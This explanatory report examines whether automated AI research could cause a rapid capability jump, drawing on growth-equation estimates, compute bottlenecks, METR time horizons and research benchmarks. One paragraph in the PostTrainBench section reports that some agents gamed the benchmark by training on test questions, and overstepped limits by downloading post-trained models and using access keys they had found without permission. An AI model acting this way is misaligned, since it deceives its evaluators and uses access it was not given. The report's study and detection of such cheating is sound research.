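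At the recent pace, effective compute grows fivefold in about eight months, so a few such gains in quick succession would matter a great deal. But each figure applies only to the benchmarks that suited the method, and gains from different methods may not add up. Ord notes that an AI system could redesign its own scaffolding within seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. These methods could add progress between main training runs, but nobody knows how much.

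### Testing and deployment

After training, a company has to test the new system and fit it into its research. Burtsev includes these steps in the development cycle and points out that some of the gain can get lost on the way, for example when AI systems produce results faster than people can review them. AI systems could take over much of the testing and reviewing. A company can also run many tests at once, but that doesn't shorten a test that takes the system a week.

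People may decide to keep this stage long. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluations before a company uses a new system internally, or limiting how much capabilities may rise within a given period. The simulations that give a sudden jump a substantial probability assume that nobody pauses for such reasons.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

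Discovering the improvements also takes time, and extra researchers can shorten this only if they can work in parallel. Trammell (2026) describes two obstacles in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a summary of the paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. First, experiments contain long chains of computations in which each step needs the result of the one before. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but finishing a single chain sooner requires better technology, such as faster chips. Second, researchers have to coordinate. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can find different things to do, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

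The growth equation includes diminishing returns to extra researchers but no limit on how fast they can make progress. If a is 0.3, a million times as many researchers make progress 63 times as fast, and a billion times as many make it 500 times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several cycles of designing, building and testing. The number of researchers who can usefully work at once is limited by the available tools, which Trammell calls parallelization technology. These include software that lets a team of AI agents divide up a project, and improving them is itself a research problem.

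Progress after full automation then depends on how quickly this limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard models still apply. If it rises more slowly than their number but faster than the technology they are improving, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

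Even in the last case, a large enough one-time increase could produce a sudden jump. Trammell expects such an increase in how many researchers can work together, because AI systems can share code and experimental records immediately and don't need years of education. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

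There is little evidence on where the limit lies. In a small experiment by SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs in the cloud, an AI agent used 16 chips to improve a program that trains a neural network. It tested 10 to 13 variants at a time and took about 8 hours to reach a result that took about 72 hours in a simulated one-by-one search. A ninefold speed-up from 16 chips is substantial, but it is weak evidence about a company with a million agents. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

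### Chips, factories and power plants

AI can improve hardware too, but those rounds take much longer. Ord estimates that developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to print the most advanced chips, would take decades. Designing a better chip for an existing factory is faster, but the factory still has to make it, and somebody has to install it in a data centre with enough power.

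The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described an extreme version of the hardware loop in 1985. If computers did the research needed to double their own speed, and the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months. Speed would become infinite after four years. Even in this scenario, which ignores manufacturing delays and diminishing returns, speed doubles only once in the first two years.

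Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year between planning a project and having it ready. On past trends, a company would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030, but these longer lead times would delay that to around 2035.

Hardware improvements are therefore unlikely to start a sudden jump within months. Chips a company ordered earlier will still arrive during that time, but their number does not depend on what its AI systems have just discovered. Better hardware could instead make an acceleration last longer. For example, chips AI systems design in the first year might come into use in the third, just as software improvements are becoming harder to find.

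### How far software can improve

Software cannot improve forever, and it may stop improving well before it reaches the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several possible reasons: the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm, some skills may lack training data, and the first AI systems to do the research may have flaws they cannot overcome.

Forethought's range for the ceiling, from a million to 10^16 times the starting efficiency, depends mostly on guesses about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of human learning. The largest guess concerns the amount of data. Language models learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of text per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). The brain has about 10^14 synapses, its rough equivalent of parameters, but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, counting one per second. If the same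 rule applied to brains, more data could make learning between 10 and 100,000 times as efficient, but the brain may follow a completely different rule.

Forethought also includes smaller factors for better teaching material, better learning algorithms and closer cooperation between AI systems. Multiplying the guesses together gives a gain over human learning of between 10^4 and 10^14. Forethought lowers the upper figure by a factor of 10,000, to 10^10, judging that 10^14 seems extremely high and may count some gains twice.

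Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700. That seven-year gain is slightly smaller than the 1,000-fold gain needed for three years of overall progress on a fixed stock of chips. This rough comparison probably makes the task look harder than it is, because the 700-fold figure leaves out improvements made after the main training and methods that help only larger models. Still, this past gain does not prove that a further million-fold gain is possible.

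The ceiling can slow progress long before software reaches it. In Forethought's simulation, r falls steadily with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 and progress begins to slow after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. That is a 10-fold gain if the ceiling is a million times the starting efficiency, and roughly a 500-fold gain if it is 10^16 times. But the steady decline is an assumption, and Burtsev points out that a major scientific advance could raise the ceiling.

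## Estimates from past research data

Fully automated research would speed itself up if r were above 1, but the only measurements of r come from past human research. If a field's research and its results both grew steadily, r is the growth rate of the results divided by the growth rate of the research. For example, if a field's workforce doubled four times while the efficiency of its products doubled twice, r is 0.5.

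### The original method

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues applied this approach to the American economy and several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors took more and more research to sustain. For the economy as a whole, they estimated r at about 0.32, so doubling the amount of research raised productivity by only about 25%. They measured research by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college.

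Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed these figures in *Estimating Idea Production*. Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27, close to the original estimate. The growth equation has two exponents, a (how much extra researchers help at any one time) and b (how quickly ideas get harder to find). Because the productivity and research records are so closely correlated (0.974), 66 years of data are worth only about three for telling a and b apart. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that the measured research had no effect on productivity. If it did have an effect, r is about 0.25, with a fairly small margin of error.

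Data like these can therefore show whether diminishing returns are strong enough to prevent an acceleration, but not how fast an acceleration would be, because that depends on the difference between a and b. The data also depend on what economists choose to count as research. Bloom and his colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, but gave up because they did not know how to add up the work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had all contributed to it.

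### Estimates for software and AI

Software offers closer comparisons. The best record that Erdil and colleagues found is for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so dividing the two gives an r of 2.4. But this method can be misleading when growth is uneven and a is small. A full statistical fit gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could well be 1. The input in the fit is also the number of tests, not people, so the result reflects the returns to running more experiments as much as the returns to labour.

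For AI, the most widely used estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who applied the growth equation to three areas of research in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. Their central values of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. Chan and colleagues report the ranges that have a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model is right:

| Area of AI research | 90% range for r |
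|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. If the estimates are taken at face value, progress is more likely than not to accelerate after full automation.

The data behind these estimates are thin. Ho and Whitfill used publication records in each area as a stand-in for research effort, and a single average growth rate for software efficiency. Erdil and colleagues had used the same approach for computer vision. They began by allowing r to be almost anything from 0.03 to 37, and one growth rate narrowed this to between 0.8 and 2.4. They warned that with so little data nobody can check whether the growth equation fits at all. The separate exponents stayed much less certain, and the exponent a could be anywhere from 0.3 to 6. Chan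 and colleagues calculated that the pace would rise tenfold in about 17 months, but they used averages of such exponents, so the true time could be very different even if r is above 1.

Ho and Whitfill have their own doubts. Counting publications in one area misses ideas that come from others. For instance, language models use residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers and came largely from computer vision. But counting every vision paper would include a lot of irrelevant work. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so measuring company research alone would make r look too low. The assumption of steady software progress is also doubtful, because progress may have accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

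Ho and Whitfill based their other estimate on staff and chips at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025 instead of publications. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They guessed that computing took two thirds of research spending and weighted the two growth rates accordingly, so total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency roughly tripled a year, which makes r about 0.96.

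But that is the return to adding people and chips together. In a software-only explosion, the chips stay fixed while labour grows. Under the Cobb–Douglas assumption, labour accounts for only a third of the effect, so r falls to about 0.3. The same correction would reduce the estimate for language models from 1.9 to about 0.6. The published values above 1 therefore support an explosion only if AI labour can replace experiment compute more easily than the Cobb–Douglas assumption allows.

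### How fast software has improved

Researchers estimate software progress indirectly, usually as the improvement that remains after accounting for growth in training compute. Economists estimate a country's productivity in much the same way, and small changes in the accounts can alter the result completely. Erdil and colleagues mention two estimates of China's productivity growth after 1978, one of 3.6% a year and one of roughly zero.

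The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues statistically analyzed hundreds of published systems. They concluded that better methods reduced the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold a year.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more computing it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer components gave less than a twofold saving. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs (an earlier type of network) to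 Transformers, gave a 7.9-fold saving. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7-fold, so estimates that multiply them can be far too high. Adding published figures for improvements they did not test, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which is about 290 times less than 22,000.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better division of computing between larger models and more data contributed another factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes contributed a factor of 2.6.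 The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

After researchers invented the Transformer in 2017, its advantage over the LSTM kept growing as companies bought more chips, and would have done so without any further discoveries. An analysis that compares each year's models with an old starting point counts this growth as new software progress, which raises the yearly rate. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of two.

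Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had considered such effects and judged them negligible because they found hardly any in their statistical fits. But newer published models also tend to have larger budgets, which makes the effects of date and budget hard to separate in a fit. A controlled experiment avoids that problem. However, the networks in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about a millionfold increase in computing. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTMs. The experiments are therefore good evidence that scale matters, but weaker evidence of how much it matters.

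The effect on r can be large. The next table uses Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that total research effort triples every year. The highest figure for software progress, the tenfold estimate mentioned earlier, comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

| Estimate of software progress | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | at most 1.5-fold | at most 0.4 |
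| Gundlach and colleagues, largest runs | 2.1-fold | 0.7 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI, whole development process | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The figures cover different years, so the table is only a rough guide, but it shows that the choice of measure alone can move r from well below 1 to well above it. At the low end, Gundlach and colleagues did not study reasoning models, which by one estimate were worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, or other improvements made after the main training. The higher estimates include gains that may have depended on growing training runs.

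Progress was also very uneven. Measured in doublings, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Because the decade contained one such discovery, its average rate of progress is a poor guide to the next twelve months. A large AI workforce might quickly find another discovery of that size, or it might spend the year on small improvements.

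### Replacing experiments with labour

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a laboratory can exchange labour for compute. It is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to chips. Laboratory A, with an elasticity of 2, uses four times as much compute per researcher, because it can run many more experiments instead of thinking hard about which ones to run. Laboratory B, with an elasticity of 0.5, can raise its compute per researcher only 1.4-fold, because somebody has to design and interpret each experiment.

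Now AI gives both laboratories 1,000 times as much research labour on the same chips. Laboratory A can use the labour to choose its experiments better and learn more from each one. At laboratory B, untested ideas pile up. The usual formula for the research effort that results is:

F = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experiment compute, L is labour and σ is the elasticity. The halves mean that both inputs start out equally important. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas case, F = √(K · L). If K stays at 1, research effort grows as follows:

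| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (laboratory A) | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 (laboratory B) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and progress on a fixed supply of chips can keep accelerating as long as r is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, they are complements, and the fixed supply of chips puts a limit on research effort. Lasting acceleration would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is unlikely, because human researchers alone could then have set off an intelligence explosion.

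However, a ceiling does not always prevent a sudden jump. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson discusses an elasticity of 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) and gets a ceiling of about 30 times today's pace, which would be more than enough. If three years of overall progress require six years of software progress, as Forethought assumes, the ceiling must be at least six times today's pace, which in this formula requires an elasticity of at least 0.72. At laboratory B's value of 0.5, no number of AI researchers could produce such a jump without more chips.

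### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and for each they estimated the number of staff, their wages, the rental price of chips and the amount of experiment compute. If companies keep their costs down, their response to changing prices shows how easily they can substitute between staff and compute.

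The main version of the estimate uses labour and total experiment compute as inputs. Over the decade, chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies used far more compute per researcher. The resulting elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so the two inputs are strong substitutes and a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

The alternative version replaces total compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest training runs. These runs grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

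Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of full-size experiments per company therefore never changes in their data, so an estimate that uses this number as an input is based on very little information. Whitfill and Wu warn that such an estimate could be badly wrong.

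Later evidence casts doubt on the assumption that experiment compute was a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. The estimate counts any training that did not directly produce a released model as an experiment. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the elasticity would not change, but if the true ratio rose or fell over the decade, the elasticity could change a lot.

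The main version has problems too. Its elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89 if chip prices are calculated differently, which is below the threshold of 1 but not clearly different from it. Using only data since 2020, the elasticity is 1.49, with a margin of error that easily includes values below 1. The alternative version stays near or below zero in all of these checks, but the fixed ratio affects all of them. Whitfill and Wu also point out that accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if total compute were the right input.

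### Whether experiments must grow with training runs

The two versions differ on whether a useful experiment must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If experiments of a fixed small size remain informative, cheaper computing lets a company run more of them. If an experiment must be, say, a hundredth of the size of the main run, a company that makes its main run ten times larger also needs experiments ten times larger, so the added computing doesn't let it run more of them.

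More efficient software does not automatically solve this. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as training runs, so both could become faster and faster. But a gain that applies equally to both leaves the ratio of their compute requirements unchanged. In Whitfill and Wu's alternative version, a company with a fixed supply of chips can still run only as many full-size experiments as before, although each one trains a better model.

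The history of the Transformer supports the view that experiments must be large. In a very small test, it would have looked like a moderate improvement over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may even do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, and researchers who saw only small tests would discard them. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes research at the University of Chicago that found, more generally, that the improvements that help most at scale need the most computing to find and confirm. If AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could find only improvements that need less computing, they might soon run out of large gains.

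However, researchers can train several small models of different sizes, measure how performance changes with size, and extend the curve to larger models. Gundlach and colleagues did this with networks that were tiny by current standards, and the Transformer's growing advantage was already visible. A laboratory that measures how quickly an improvement grows with scale, as well as how large it is, may recognise a valuable method long before it can afford a full-size test.

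Extrapolation can also go wrong. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used small training runs to work out how developers should divide computing between larger models and more data. Their rule gave too little weight to data, and a team at DeepMind corrected it in 2022. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the old rule would have wasted almost three quarters of the computing in a 2023 training run. The rule was wrong partly because the experiments were too small. But the OpenAI researchers had also left some parameters out of their count and used an unsuitable training schedule, and they could have avoided those mistakes with more careful work and no extra chips.

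Whitfill and Wu's model includes how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs to large ones. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the full size as from a full-size one, they can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant factor like this doesn't affect whether progress keeps accelerating, because it multiplies the number of experiments only once. But if AI systems doing the research became steadily better at extrapolating, the number of useful experiments would grow along with the labour, and the shortage would ease. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a fixed supply of chips would stop an explosion, and no historical data bear on it, because AI systems were not yet doing the extrapolating.

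Compute per researcher has already changed by orders of magnitude, yet research has not halted for lack of researchers or compute. That is hard to reconcile with a low elasticity of substitution between labour and total compute. It is much weaker evidence about substitution between labour and full-size experiments, because the number of those experiments per researcher may have changed far less.

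### What the historical record leaves out

People did nearly all the research in these records, and staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year at most. Full automation could multiply research labour by hundreds within months, while the stock of chips hardly changed. No company has been in that position, so estimates of its effect must extrapolate far beyond the data. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested the growth equation mainly against growth of a few percent a year.

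AI researchers might also need more or less compute per useful result than human researchers do. They would need more if they were better at running experiments than at choosing them, and less if they had better judgement than people.

Because labour and compute grew together, we cannot tell from the data how much progress either would have produced alone. Investment can also be a result of progress as well as a cause, since companies hire more people and buy more chips when a field looks promising. Erdil and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in the case of Stockfish but did not find a way to do so. They note that the resulting bias could go in either direction.

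Finally, r can change over time. Researchers may have used up the easier improvements to Transformers, in which case r is now lower than its average over the past decade. But reasoning models opened a new area where many easy improvements may remain, which would make r higher. The estimates of software progress cover 2012 to 2023, before most work on reasoning models began.

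## Tests of AI systems and of researchers using them

Tests can show how good AI systems are at research now more directly than data on past research can. Some measure what an AI system can do alone, and others measure how much it helps a person. But no test measures how much AI speeds up a whole research organisation, which is what a sudden jump depends on.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they pay skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as possible, and average the times of the successful attempts. An AI system then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is:

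P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. If β were 1, a value chosen only for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks.

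Failures also cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a long horizon can therefore still consistently fail at some much shorter tasks.

The human times come from people new to the task, like recently hired contractors. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do 27 hours of an experienced employee's work.

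### The results of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

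A doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten every year. This is no faster than the rate Chan and colleagues give for the period since 2024, so it is evidence that rapid progress has continued, not that it has recently sped up. Three years of progress at this rate would mean ten doublings. If those ten doublings happened within twelve months, the horizon would double every five weeks and grow from 27 hours to about 27,000 hours, or almost 14 years of full-time work. METR could not measure a horizon that long directly, because it cannot time people on such long tasks. It would only see models solve every task in its collection.

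METR also found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which turns vertical at a definite date. But the data end before AI systems wrote much of the code at AI companies.

Research also requires judgement, for example in choosing what to work on. Training on checked answers has improved models at programming and mathematics, but it is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. METR therefore included tasks that people have to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet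 newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Perhaps a design can pass the bar without being good enough to use. Such grades show improvement but cannot be turned into a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Why horizons are getting harder to measure

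In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The new collection was soon nearly too easy. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are few very long tasks and that METR often has to guess how long people would need for them. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this collection.

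This much noise makes it easy to see an acceleration that isn't there. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 12 hours, which implies a doubling every two months. Cotra decided that a January forecast, with a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, had been much too cautious. But the highest horizon on METR's new tasks in November was 27 hours, which implies a doubling only about every eight months since Opus 4.6. Neither calculation is a good guide to the trend, because the 12-hour estimate was so uncertain and METR changed the tasks before the 27-hour estimate.

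The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon changes by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. But if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could also be wrong, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether it had.

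A tenfold increase in time horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this casts more doubt on the earlier part of the trend than on the recent part.

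### Benchmarks that imitate AI research

Some tests use tasks from AI research itself. In RE-Bench, an early example, AI agents and human experts compete on seven machine-learning problems under time limits. METR uses tasks from RE-Bench to measure time horizons.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a larger part of the process: post-training, which turns a raw language model that has only learned to continue text into a useful assistant. In each run, an agent receives a small raw model and has ten hours on one advanced chip to improve its score on one benchmark. The agent gets internet access, but no training data or starting code. There are four models and seven benchmarks, which make 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, the use of software tools, health advice and creative writing. The agent trains a different and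 much smaller model, so the experiment does not test whether an AI system can modify itself.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model's programming ability. It began with about 203,000 training examples, but the training timed out after almost six hours, when it was only 38% complete. The agent then cut the examples to 20,000, fixed a missing file, and had time for one more training run with 30,000. The model's score rose from 0% to 37%.

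The newest results come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which also introduces a system of several cooperating agents. The scores in the table are weighted averages over all the benchmarks.

| Who did the post-training | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nobody (raw models) | 7.5 |
| Nobody (raw models shown a few solved examples) | 18.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, released September 2025 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, released November 2025 | 17.1 |
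| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2, using the TrainExplorer system | 39.0 |
| The companies that made the models | 51.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than three times as high as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released less than a year earlier. But part of what agents teach a raw model is to answer in the right format, and showing it a few solved examples achieves much of this without any training. GPT-5.6 Sol closes 66% of the gap to the companies' own models when measured from the raw-model score without examples (7.5%), and 55% when measured from the score with them (18.1%).

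The comparison with companies is also uneven. Company teams use thousands of hours of chip time but have to produce a general assistant, whereas the agent can train for just one benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol beats the companies at using software tools (94% to 85%) but is far behind in competition mathematics (8% to 29%).

Better organisation of the work can raise the score without a better model. With Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, GLM-5.2 scores 31.7% and usually keeps refining whichever training method it tried first. The TrainExplorer system gives it a library of more than 300 research papers and makes it change one part of the training at a time, so it can tell what helped. It then switches methods about four times as often and scores 39.0%. But people designed the system and the rules for choosing the papers, so the gain is partly due to human work.

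Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading models that companies had already post-trained, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues use another AI system to check for violations of the benchmark's rules, and they give any run it catches the raw model's score. Inside a company, an undetected false improvement could waste expensive experiments.

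### Open-ended research

PostTrainBench gives the agent a number to increase, and AI agents can do well on difficult research problems of this kind. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on its automated weak-to-strong researcher, a group of agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using guidance from a weaker one. This problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents got better results than a limited human effort had. The agents' score depended on how well the strong model performed, so they could always tell whether an idea had worked.

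Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens without such a score. They obtained two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, additional credits for chips, and internet access. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then graded the result.

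The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas similar to the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with hours left and more than half of the AI budget unspent, so a shortage of time or money does not explain the result.

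Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But a second attempt at one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Companies have since released stronger models, but Chan and colleagues report that one of them, GPT-6, still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

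AI systems have done better in anonymous peer review. For example, one of three workshop papers written by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because developers can submit many papers and publicise only the successes, and because reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

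The more AI research depends on this sort of judgement, the more these failures make a sudden jump less likely. A company does not need its AI systems to write good conference papers. Much software progress comes from reducing the computing power needed for training, which a computer can measure. People could also choose the questions and leave the engineering to agents. But a search guided by scores on small tests could miss another discovery like the Transformer, and any judgement people still have to supply would remain a bottleneck.

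### Trials with software developers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them faster. The best models at the time had time horizons of about an hour or two on METR's tasks, so a model can do substantial work alone and still slow down an expert who has to instruct it and check the results.

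METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In the results, published in February 2026, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast, and the new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include a small slowdown.

But by then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks from the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

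An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI halves the total from 80 hours to 40. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks to the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound, although it notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. Other problems make the estimate harder to interpret. Some developers did unrelated work while an agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken. Some produced work of a different quality with AI, or chose different tasks because AI was available. If AI turns a 20-hour task into a 2-hour one, but nobody would have spent 20 hours on it, the benefit is worth less than 18 hours of labour. METR believes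 that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The trial predates the models that now reach 27 hours.

### Test results and real work

AI-written code can pass automatic tests and still not be good enough to use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary, reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a standard programming benchmark. Some of the code was poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR also found that AI agents do much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when the scoring is automatic. Benchmark results don't include the time people spend repairing or rejecting such work.

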